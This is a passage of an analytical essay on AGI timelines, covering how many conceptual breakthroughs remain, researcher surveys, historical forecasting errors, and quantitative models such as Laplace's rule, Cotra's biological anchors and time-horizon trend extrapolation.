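On the first definition, the two bounds have met. If AGI existed in February 2026, then seventy years of research and the training runs of the time were enough to build it without a complete theory of intelligence. The claim that theory must come first would then be false.

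The other three definitions still give a lower bound, but it rests on failures that have quickly become less common. The share of freelance projects that AI systems failed to complete fell from 97.5% to 59% in thirteen months. This bound shows that the models of November 2026 did not meet the definitions. The next generation could meet them, or it could take another thirty years of work.

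## How many conceptual breakthroughs remain

How soon AGI can be built depends largely on how many new ideas its builders still need, but people disagree about what counts as a conceptual breakthrough. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. This was arguably a breakthrough, because simply enlarging GPT-4 wouldn't have produced o1, but it could also be called good engineering, because reinforcement learning was decades old. A researcher who expects no more breakthroughs and one who expects two may therefore be predicting the same work.

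### From no missing ideas to a new approach

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, comes close to saying that no more conceptual breakthroughs are needed. In 2017 he wrote a note on the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, which holds that a few inputs, such as the amount of computation and the quantity and quality of the data, matter far more than clever techniques. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still believed it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that his company was "now confident we know how to build AGI".

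In 2025 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, told TIME that AGI could be five to ten years away, given a few big breakthroughs beyond today's language models, a forecast that appears in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). That December he said he suspected one or two more breakthroughs would be needed, though he allowed that scaling might be enough. His forecast has since shortened, and in October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that he expected AGI within two to three years. That leaves little time to find a new idea and build a system around it, so he presumably thinks either that fewer breakthroughs are needed or that his researchers are already working on them.

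Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, now runs Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told Patel that the "age of scaling" had lasted from 2020 to 2025 and that AI was returning to an age of research, with bigger computers. He thought a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. A few days later he added that scaling the current approach would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

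Other researchers want to start from a different approach:

- Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, has argued since at least 2022 that a machine should learn to predict the consequences of actions in the physical world, and that language models won't get there. He left Meta in late 2025 to found a company on this idea, and in March 2026 it raised about a billion dollars, so he has not moved.
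- Richard Sutton told Patel in September 2025 that language models are a dead end because they imitate what people write and have no goals of their own. He wants machines to learn from the results of their own actions, as animals do, and said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.
- François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, wants to combine neural networks with a search over short computer programs, and started a company to do it in January 2025. That August he said he had cut his forecast for AGI from about ten years to about five, because models had begun to cope with problems unlike those in their training data.
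- Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks need to work together with explicit symbols and rules. In December 2024 he bet the policy researcher Miles Brundage that AI would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. One task is to turn proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose into a form that a computer can check. Models came close to that in 2026, when they produced computer-checked versions of their own new proofs.
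- Rodney Brooks, whose comparison of deep learning with aeroplanes appeared earlier, wrote in September 2025 that today's humanoid robots won't learn to use their hands by watching videos. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and nobody has a tradition of recording what they sense, as people have with pictures and sound.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* describes a growing number of researchers who see language models as a dead end. These five critics agree much more about what is wrong with language models than about what to do instead. AGI would take about five breakthroughs if it needed all their proposals, and one if any single proposal were enough. It may also be that none of the proposals is necessary.

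Sutskever, Sutton, Chollet and Brooks made these remarks in 2025, before models proved long-standing conjectures and learned the ARC-AGI-3 games. Most of these critics would call mathematics and small video games the easy cases, so the results don't refute their remarks. But Chollet designed the ARC tests to measure an ability that he thought language models lacked, so the models' rapid progress on them is evidence that this ability doesn't need a separate approach.

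Most of these people also have a stake in the answer. Amodei and Altman need investors to believe that more computing power will bring AGI, while LeCun, Sutskever and Chollet need investors to believe that it won't. This is a good reason to give more weight to their arguments than to their confidence, though it doesn't make any of them wrong.

### What larger groups of researchers expect

The most widely quoted evidence that ideas are missing comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), published in March 2025 alongside the findings of a panel of 24 experienced researchers. Of the 475 respondents, about 20% were students, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation, and 19% worked in corporate research. Slightly over half were in North America.

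Of the respondents who rated how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The survey had 475 respondents, who chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body, while AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality*, another chapter of the report, puts the share for its own topic at 36%. If the AGI questions drew a share in that range, about 150 to 260 people answered them, and those people chose the topic because it interested them. News reports commonly treated the 76% as a share of all 475. For example, TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* refers to a survey of 475 researchers in which 76% doubted that more computing power and data would be enough.

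It is also unclear what the respondents were doubting. TechSpot took "scaling up" to mean adding computing power and data to current models. A respondent could equally have taken it to include the new reasoning models, which were only a few months old, or any system that uses neural networks. Respondents could also have answered "unlikely" whether they expected AGI in 2028 after one modest improvement or in 2128 after a scientific revolution. The survey is decent evidence that many academics in early 2025 thought something was missing, but not of how much was missing or how long it would take to find.

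Of those who took the reasoning part of the survey, 61.8% estimated that symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit statements by fixed rules, would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. The mathematical results of 2026 came mainly from neural networks, with help from symbolic programs that check proofs but don't find them. It is hard to say what half of a system would mean, but respondents probably had a larger symbolic part in mind than proof checkers.

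A smaller study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), may help explain why so many academics have doubts. It reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at leading AI companies, four who used to, and nine academics. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through steady improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome.

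Participants gave several explanations for the disagreement. One former company researcher said that people inside the companies remembered objections from two and four years earlier that had turned out to be false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism after decades of broken promises in AI, and one participant said that anyone who talks about self-improving AI in a university risks looking like a crackpot. Sceptics replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. Some company researchers admitted that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies, which would produce a split even if nobody changed their mind.

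Field and colleagues invited 182 people to get these 25, and found many of them through papers, workshops or personal contacts related to self-improving AI, so the proportions mean little. The pattern still matters for interpreting the AAAI survey, because two thirds of its respondents were at universities and a similar survey of company staff would probably have found far fewer doubters.

### Four abilities that people name as missing

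The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists shortcomings that the AAAI panel saw in current systems. These systems struggle to plan far ahead, can't learn continuously, lack a structured memory of past events, and have a shallow grasp of cause and effect and of the physical world. Sutskever and others would add that the systems need too many examples.

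**Learning continuously.** Once a language model has been trained, its weights stay fixed until it is trained again. The model can use the information in a conversation, but it doesn't get better at a job by doing it for six months, as an employee would. In a June 2025 essay, Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, sending them away when they make a mistake, and giving written notes to the next student. However good the notes were, no student would play well on the first attempt.

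Continuing to update the weights, the obvious solution, can make a network forget what it already knows. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to a number, then taught it to add two, and it quickly lost the ability to add one. Large models have the same problem. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a language model new facts by ordinary retraining, and its score on general-knowledge questions fell by 89%. They then gave the model a large table of memory entries and changed only the few that each new fact used unusually heavily. It learned the new facts just as well, and its score fell by only 11%.

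The test used simple facts, and nobody has shown that the method can teach a model a profession. But the method required no new theory of learning, only a more careful choice of which weights to change. Amodei told Patel that continual learning might not be a barrier, because a model with broad enough training and room for a long record of its work could learn a job without changing its weights.

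**Learning from few examples.** Sutskever told Patel about two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He expects the second to have the better career, and compares language models to the first. People need far less experience than models, and he thinks this shows that people generalise much better. If so, models will do badly wherever examples are scarce, which includes most frontier research and many jobs inside a single company.

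In September 2025 Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues at Stanford studied how to train language models when data are scarce but computing power isn't. They combined known techniques, including repeating the data, penalising large weights much more heavily than usual and averaging the predictions of several models. This matched the performance of standard training on about five times as much data. They worked with 200 million tokens, roughly what someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in by the age of fourteen. In the earlier thirty-year comparison, Chinchilla used about 3,000 times as much text as a person. A fivefold saving would reduce that to about 600 times, so these known techniques would still leave most of the gap.

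However, a trained model can learn from very few examples, even though its training took so many. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book and a word list for Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra worked out most of the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than the typical person. An employer who wants a model to learn a new filing system cares about this learning after training, not about how many books the model was trained on. If learning after training keeps improving, AGI may not require training as efficient as a human child's learning.

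**Models of the physical world.** A person carrying a full cup through a doorway can imagine what would happen if they turned too quickly. A world model lets a machine make similar predictions about how its actions would change a situation. The AAAI panel's chapter on embodied AI gives the usual argument for needing one, which is that writers leave out everyday facts readers already know, and watching video doesn't teach a machine how to act. A machine that acts can also test its ideas about what causes what. But the chapter also says that a body isn't strictly necessary for learning causes, and that there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles to building machines as skilled as humans in the physical world.

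Several groups built much better world models in 2025. LeCun's team at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan a robot arm's movements in laboratories it had never seen, and it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects successfully in 65% to 80% of attempts. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 turned written descriptions into scenes that a user could walk around in for a few minutes before they lost consistency. Danijar Hafner and colleagues trained an agent, Dreamer 4, inside a world model it had learned from recordings of people playing Minecraft. The agent then collected diamonds in the real game, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without having practised there.

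These systems are far from a toddler's competence, and they stay consistent for only a few minutes, which isn't much use for planning a day. But they are large neural networks trained on large amounts of data, which suggests that LeCun's goal may not require abandoning the methods he criticises. A world model also matters more for HLMI than for AGI as defined here, because HLMI includes all physical work, while an accountant or a mathematician can manage without knowing how a full cup behaves.

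**Reliable long-term memory.** Someone who manages a building site or treats a patient for years needs to recall small details from months ago when they become relevant. A language model can take into account only the text that fits in its context window. When a project outgrows the window, the software around the model has to summarise the earlier work or save it in files, and the model loses whatever the software leaves out. Models also use a long window unevenly. In July 2025 the database company Chroma tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as the text got longer, even when the task was only to copy out a list of repeated words.

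Researchers are working on both the model and the software. *Titans*, a Google paper from the turn of 2025, added a small network that keeps learning while the main model reads, storing more of whatever is unexpected. The team used it on texts of more than two million tokens. The ARC-AGI-3 results are better evidence that software can help a lot, since GPT-6 Astra scored far higher when the software preserved its reasoning between moves. But those games last minutes or hours, so the results don't show that the same software would work for a year-long project.

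The four names probably stand for fewer than four separate breakthroughs. A model that could safely update its weights every day would also have a long-term memory, and if it could learn from a few examples, it could learn about the physical world from modest practice. Researchers have made progress on all four by extending existing methods, which favours the view that few new ideas are missing. But we would also see partial progress if those methods were going to fall short, just as better aeroplanes don't reach the Moon in Brooks's analogy.

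### How well people foresee breakthroughs

Experts may be unable to count the missing ideas, and Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argued that they also cannot feel when a field is getting close. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, written before any of today's language models existed, begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but only 10% did when two actors in the room ignored it. Yudkowsky inferred that people hold back mainly because they fear looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works by making it socially acceptable to leave. He predicted that no event would do the same for AGI, because every sign of it would be open to argument.

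He supported this with cases in which experts misjudged their own field. In 1901, after disappointing glider trials that summer, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. Months later, wind-tunnel tests showed the brothers what was wrong, and in 1903 they flew. We know of the remark because Wilbur repeated it in a 1908 speech, as a joke at his own expense.

Nuclear energy is the other main case. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Yudkowsky describes this as a remark about fission, which wasn't discovered until 1938. Rutherford was talking about firing particles at atoms one by one, and he was right that this uses far more energy than it releases. Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech in London,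 was annoyed by it, and within weeks thought of a way around the problem. If an atom released two neutrons whenever one neutron hit it, each reaction would set off more, and the process would sustain itself.

Szilard didn't know which element could sustain a chain reaction, a part of the story people often leave out, and he spent years testing the wrong ones. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent on the chain reaction secret, and suggested withdrawing it. That same week, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin sent off the paper that led to the discovery of fission in uranium. At least two ideas had therefore been missing in 1933. Rutherford didn't foresee the chain reaction, which Szilard thought of within weeks, and Szilard had given up on finding a suitable element by the time fission was discovered.

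Enrico Fermi's forecast was less mistaken than Yudkowsky suggests. In 1939 Fermi thought there was only a 10% chance that a chain reaction in uranium was possible, and he called that chance remote. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten percent isn't remote if it means that we may die of it. Fermi ran a chain reaction three years later, but someone who gives ten different things a 10% chance each should expect about one of them to happen.

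Yudkowsky explains the pattern by how experts estimate the time to a breakthrough. They imagine building the thing with the tools and ideas they have, find that they can't, and convert that sense of difficulty into a number of decades. It feels just as difficult whether the missing idea is fifty years away or two. Tools also improve quickly. He estimates that in 2017 one graduate student could do in a week almost anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. The people closest to success also know things that others don't. While Fermi's reactor was running in Chicago in 1942, most physicists outside the project would still have thought a working reactor was far off.

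At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far away, he also asked for the least impressive thing that they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, he got two answers. One was having a robot unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was scoring 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, which many people then thought required common sense. The best programs at the time scored 50% to 60%. Language models reached about 90% in 2019, shortly after the two years were up, so the panellist's prediction was only just right.

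A natural reply is that Yudkowsky picked his cases because they are surprising. People rarely retell the forecasts of "fifty years" that proved right, and many experts have predicted advances too early. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, opening a United Nations conference, predicted that people would learn to control nuclear fusion for energy within two decades. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A commenter on the website MetaFilter made this point about Yudkowsky's essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), noting that people had been saying AI was ten years away for longer than the commenter had been alive.

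The reply succeeds against anyone who uses these cases to argue that AGI is probably near. To estimate how often something forecast to be fifty years away arrives in two, we would have to collect all such forecasts, including the unremarkable ones. The reply is weaker against Yudkowsky's own claim, because he grants that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. He concludes that the forecast carries little information either way, and the cases of Bhabha and Simon support that conclusion.

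A LessWrong commenter on the essay offered the analogy of rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one. You should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds, and knowing this in advance doesn't improve the forecast. The analogy fits a single lucky idea very well. It fits AI less well now than in 2017, because time horizons, training losses and the success rate on freelance projects have all moved steadily in one direction, whereas earlier die rolls show no progress toward a one. These trends can help forecast work that existing methods can reach, but not ideas that nobody has had.

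### Whether AI is shortening the wait

In all the historical cases, people did the research. If AI systems can do it too, the missing ideas might arrive much sooner than past experience suggests, however many there are.

OpenAI published the most detailed figures in *Research acceleration* (November 2026), which reports how its coding agents were affecting its own work. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success depended heavily on the kind of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing the complex code that runs finished models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users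 up to $23,000.

Those figures describe tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they probably overstate how much of the whole job agents can do. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, an earlier OpenAI report showed that people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and that people still set the research priorities. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that high-level planning made up only a small part of what the agents did. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot, so it is unknown how many of the extra experiments were due to the agents.

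More discouragingly, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. An internal index of its models' capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. Then on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

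These statements conflict less than they seem to. Kavukcuoglu used "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which can be useful without changing the overall trend. Google also released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, so he may have been describing later work than the report covered. And a steady trend doesn't rule out a contribution from AI. Progress in computer chips stayed roughly steady for decades, but in 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that sustaining it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If ideas in AI are getting harder to find, AI's help might be keeping the trend from slowing. Still, the October finding deserves more weight because it came from a measurement, while the November remark came from an interview.

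The amount of code AI produces can be a misleading measure of how much of the thinking it has automated. The News International reports that the share of Google's code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from 44% in April to 91% in September. Yet around 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

Fifteen of the 25 researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them said the hard part is judging ideas, since a model can easily produce a thousand. A doctoral student explained that most ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical in their data. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the valuable ones, so there is little good data for models to learn that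 skill from.

Suppose a team takes five years to reach the next breakthrough, spending four on writing code, running experiments and fixing faults, and one on deciding what to try. If AI makes the four years of work ten times faster, the total falls to 1.4 years. A thousandfold speedup would save less than five more months, because people would still need a year for the decisions. Computing power also came up as a limit in eleven of the interviews by Field and colleagues. Experiments that have to wait for chips won't finish ten times sooner just because agents wrote the code faster.

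The example may be too pessimistic about ideas, though. Trying ten times as many things partly makes up for poor judgement about which to try, as it did in natural selection. In mathematics, AI systems have already found ideas that people had missed for decades. Proofs are unusually easy to check, whereas a new way of training a model may show its value only after an expensive run. But researchers can use scaling laws to predict a lot about large runs from small ones, so ideas in AI research are easier to check than those in most sciences.

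One company researcher told Field and colleagues that AI's time horizon, the length of task it can carry out, could be used to predict the timing of AI progress. Horizons were then one to two hours, and the researcher thought another five doublings might bring them to 40 hours, about a working week. By November 2026 the longest had reached 27 hours, more than four of those doublings in a little over a year. Horizons have grown about as fast as the researcher hoped, but they don't measure whether AI can choose the right task, which the people interviewed mostly thought was harder than carrying one out.

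## Turning bounds on difficulty into dates

Nobody knows the chance that AGI will arrive in a given year, so forecasters have to estimate it. They have used the record of failed attempts to build it, guesses about missing ideas, the amount of computation in brains, and trends in what AI systems can do.

### The record of failure

In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to expect from repeated trials when the chance of success is unknown. His rule assumes that the chance is the same in every trial and that, before the first one, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures in a row, the probability of at least one success in the next m trials is

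m / (n + m + 1)

If we count each year since the Dartmouth summer of 1956 as a trial, there have been 70 failures. The chance of AGI in the next ten years is then 10/81, or about 12%.

The same rule would have given absurd advice in 1956. With no failures yet, it put the chance of AGI at 1/2 in the first year and 10/11 in the first ten. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, generalised the rule in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021) so that forecasters can choose a more sensible starting point. If the chance of success in the first trial is 1/N, the probability of at least one success in the next m trials, after n failures, is

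m / (N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule. Davidson chose N by looking at how often comparable efforts succeed, such as attempts by serious scientific fields to build ambitious technologies and attempts by mathematicians to prove conjectures. He thought values from 100 to 1,000 were reasonable and favoured about 300. With N = 300, the chance for the next ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%. With 100 it is 5.6%, and with 1,000 it is 0.9%.

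Seventy years without AGI barely change these lower figures. Someone who started at 1 in 300 would now put the chance for the next year at 1 in 370. People who expected in 1956 that AGI would be hard should be only slightly discouraged that it hasn't arrived, and their forecast still depends mostly on the N they chose.

The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. A year of work by a few dozen researchers in the 1960s was a much smaller attempt than a year of work by today's industry. The table applies Laplace's rule to three ways of counting trials. The second assumes that the largest training runs have grown from about 10^6 FLOP in the late 1950s to 10^27 now and will keep growing fivefold a year. The third assumes, purely for illustration, that research effort has grown by 10% a year since 1956 and will continue to do so, and it divides all the effort so far into 1,000 equal trials.

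| What counts as a trial | Failures so far | Trials in the next ten years | Chance of AGI in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 70 | 10 | 12% |
| A tenfold increase in the largest training run | 21 | 7 | 24% |
| A fixed amount of research effort | 1,000 | 1,596 | 61% |

Growing effort raises the chance because the next ten years would contain more research than the previous seventy. The 24% is probably too high, since a training run of 10^34 FLOP may still be too expensive in 2036. Davidson tried similar definitions of a trial, counting each 1% increase in total research, or in the size of the largest training run, as one trial. In 2021, his central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%.

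The starting date also matters, at least under Laplace's rule. Someone who thinks serious attempts began in 2012 with deep learning counts only 14 failures, which gives a probability of 10/25, or 40%. With N = 300, the same change raises the probability only from 2.6% to 3.1%.

All these versions ignore partial progress. They count 2026 and 1974 equally as failures, although AI systems proved famous conjectures in 2026 and none in 1974. Davidson called his priors "semi-informative" because he deliberately left out this kind of evidence. He meant them as a starting point to update with other evidence, and they are reasonable for that use.

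### Waiting for missing ideas

If AGI needs k more conceptual breakthroughs, and they arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of having all of them within t years is

1 − e^(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

The expression after the minus sign is the chance that fewer than k breakthroughs arrive in that time. Suppose two breakthroughs are missing and one arrives every five years on average. Over five years λt is 1, so the chance of getting both is 1 − e^(−1) × 2, or 26%. If AI makes research three times faster, λt is 3 and the chance is 1 − e^(−3) × 4, or 80%.

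These inputs are illustrative. Counting three breakthroughs since 2012 (deep learning's success that year, the transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024) gives a rate of roughly one every five years, but a historian of the field could easily list ten. The number of breakthroughs still needed is even harder to know, and the estimated date depends heavily on it.

| Breakthroughs missing | Chance within five years, one every five years | The same, with research three times faster |
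|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 95% |
| 2 | 26% | 80% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 18% |

A forecaster who can't choose between these rows should average the probabilities. With equal weight on each row, the chance is 30% at the slower pace and 65% at the faster one. Most of the 30% comes from the possibility that only one idea is missing, so the forecast depends much more on whether k might be small than on its average value.

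The formula also assumes that ideas arrive from a single stream. If a separate group of researchers is looking for each of the two missing ideas, and each group takes five years on average, the chance that both succeed within five years is 0.63², or 40%, rather than 26%. A company also needs time to build a system around the last idea, which lowers the chance. If that takes two years, both ideas have to arrive within three, and the 26% falls to 12%.

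A person can use this model to check whether their beliefs fit together. Someone who is sure that five breakthroughs are missing, expects them at the historical pace and also expects AGI by 2031 has made a mistake. But the model can't supply k or λ, and as the history of nuclear energy showed, even researchers may not know how many ideas they lack.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra measured difficulty in computation instead of counting ideas. Her draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), estimated when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI", which she defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared the compute this training might take with the compute a company could buy in each future year.

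For the amount required, she used six reference points, or anchors. The lifetime and evolution anchors are the two described earlier, for a brain growing up and for all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history. Three more anchors estimate the cost of training a neural network about as large as a brain, using

C = F × H × D

Here F is the number of operations the network performs per second of its own experience, D is the number of examples it needs, and H is the horizon, the number of seconds it must act before its performance can be measured. With F at 10^16, H at 30 seconds and D at 3×10^13, the total is about 10^31 FLOP. Cotra's short horizons ran to about 17 minutes, her medium ones to about 12 days and her long ones to about 32 years. The last anchor, based on the genome, assumes a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, trained over long horizons.

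The table gives Cotra's weights and her median estimates of the compute needed for training with 2020 methods. The last two columns show when a company would reach each total if it started from 10^23 FLOP in 2020, roughly the amount used to train GPT-3, and its effective compute grew by a factor of 3.6 or 10.7 a year. Effective compute includes both extra operations and better use of them, so a method that halves the operations needed doubles effective compute.

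| Anchor | Weight | Compute required (FLOP) | Year reached at 3.6 times a year | Year reached at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Network, short horizon | 20% | 10^31 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 10% | 3×10^33 | 2039 | 2030 |
| Network, medium horizon | 30% | 3×10^34 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Network, long horizon | 15% | 10^38 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

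The weights add up to 90%. Cotra reserved the other 10% for the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

For the medium-horizon network, the gap between 10^23 and 3×10^34 is a factor of 3×10^11. Closing it takes about 21 years at the slower rate (log(3×10^11)/log(3.6)) and about 11 years at the faster one.

Cotra's own calculation was more detailed and gave later dates. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, and that better methods would halve the compute required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach a billion dollars by 2025, then double every two years until it was about 1% of the US economy. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, she estimated a 10% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80%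 by 2100.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. Her main reason was that AI would only have to automate most AI research to transform the world, rather than nearly every remote worker's job, because the automated researchers could then build AI to do the other jobs. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she put the chance of near-full automation of AI research that year at 10%, and the chance of AI that outperforms the top human experts at 5%. She soon wrote that her 14 January forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

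### What went wrong with the anchors

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander found that Cotra's report had predicted the growth in spending and the fall in chip prices fairly well but had greatly underestimated how fast methods improve. She expected the compute needed for a given result to fall by a factor of about 1.3 a year, but it fell by about 3.0. Combined with a 3.6-fold yearly increase in computation, partly from longer training runs, this gives the 10.7 in the table. The analyst John Crox put the newer growth rates into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, also by Davidson, and it gave AGI in 2030.

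Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which researchers in 2019 matched the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 network, with 44 times less computation. The computation needed had halved about every 16 months. She assumed that progress on transformative AI would be slower, because nobody could practise on it directly. Alexander's explanation is that most of the easy improvements in image recognition had already been made, while many remained at the frontier of AI.

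The error was also larger than Cotra's model allowed for, since it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those Alexander now considers typical. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, had pointed out one cause years before. Cotra used single values for inputs such as the rate of improvement in methods, when she should have used ranges. Someone who is unsure whether methods improve by a factor of 1.3 or 3 a year should be unsure about the date by decades.

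Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that how much computation a brain uses doesn't determine how much a machine with a different design will use, so a figure taken from biology can't fix a date. A similar method had led Moravec in 1988 to expect human-level machines by around 2010. Yudkowsky also distrusted Cotra's median because it was about thirty years away, as AI forecasts have tended to be regardless of when people made them.

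Yudkowsky is right that biology doesn't fix the amount of compute needed. Within AI, too, better design reduced the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance by a factor of 44 in seven years. But Cotra's model already lowers the compute requirement every year, and a faster reduction would have put its dates close to today's forecasts. Yudkowsky would answer that a new kind of design could lower the requirement suddenly, by an amount we couldn't predict from past rates.

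Alexander thinks that no such shift had occurred by 2026. He thinks Yudkowsky was right to argue that dates before 2050 were likely because either deep learning would pay off quickly or people would find something better, but he thinks deep learning did pay off quickly. The LessWrong post *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that reasoning models were exactly the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 probably used at most ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before, so letting models think for longer accounted for much of the improvement. A commenter on the post objected that thinking for longer soon costs more than hiring a person.

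Reasoning models weakened the link between training compute and ability that Cotra's method relies on. But they still run on large pretrained networks, and they fit steady improvement in methods much better than a leap that would make the anchors irrelevant.

The LessWrong post makes a stronger criticism of how Cotra combined her anchors. Errors in rough guesses partly cancel only when every guess has some connection to the truth. For example, multiplying five such guesses, each off by a factor of two in a random direction, typically gives a result that is off by less than a factor of five. But more than 90% of the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, tiny worms whose computation has no obvious bearing on how people became intelligent. The post cites this as a sign that the process for choosing anchors had gone wrong. Alexander replies that the anchors at the two extremes cancel out, and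 that keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the forecast. His reply defends the forecast's median, but the spread still depends on anchors that few people believe.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure to sound reasonable, rather than the model, may have determined Cotra's result. On this view, a forecaster with a different estimate of progress would have adjusted some other input until the date looked respectable again. Alexander answered that there was only one usable study of progress in methods at the time, so Cotra had little choice. The commenter replied that her 2022 update shortened the forecast through several changes, none of which was simply a faster rate for methods. Nobody can settle what influenced her, but the model leaves a lot of room for judgement. Even with the same six anchors, choosing between constant growth rates of 3.6 and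 10.7 moves the evolution anchor by fifteen years.

### Extending a trend

Extending a trend requires no estimate of what a brain does. If the time horizon is now H₀ and doubles every d months, it will reach a target H after

d × log₂(H/H₀) months

METR's longest horizon in November 2026 was 27 hours, and it was doubling about every 3.6 months. A person works about 2,000 hours in a year. Reaching that would take 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months, which points to September 2028. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take 2.6 doublings, which points to late summer 2027.

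The wait for a 2,000-hour horizon depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting point. Ramez Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal data suggested that horizons on everyday work could be about 33 times shorter than on benchmarks. Starting 33 times lower adds five doublings, or 18 months. If the doubling time went back to seven months, the wait would grow from 22 months to 43.

Doubling times have changed this much before. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* used a doubling time of 170 days and projected that AI would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks in about four years. That is between eight and nine doublings, which would take about two and a half years at 3.6 months each.

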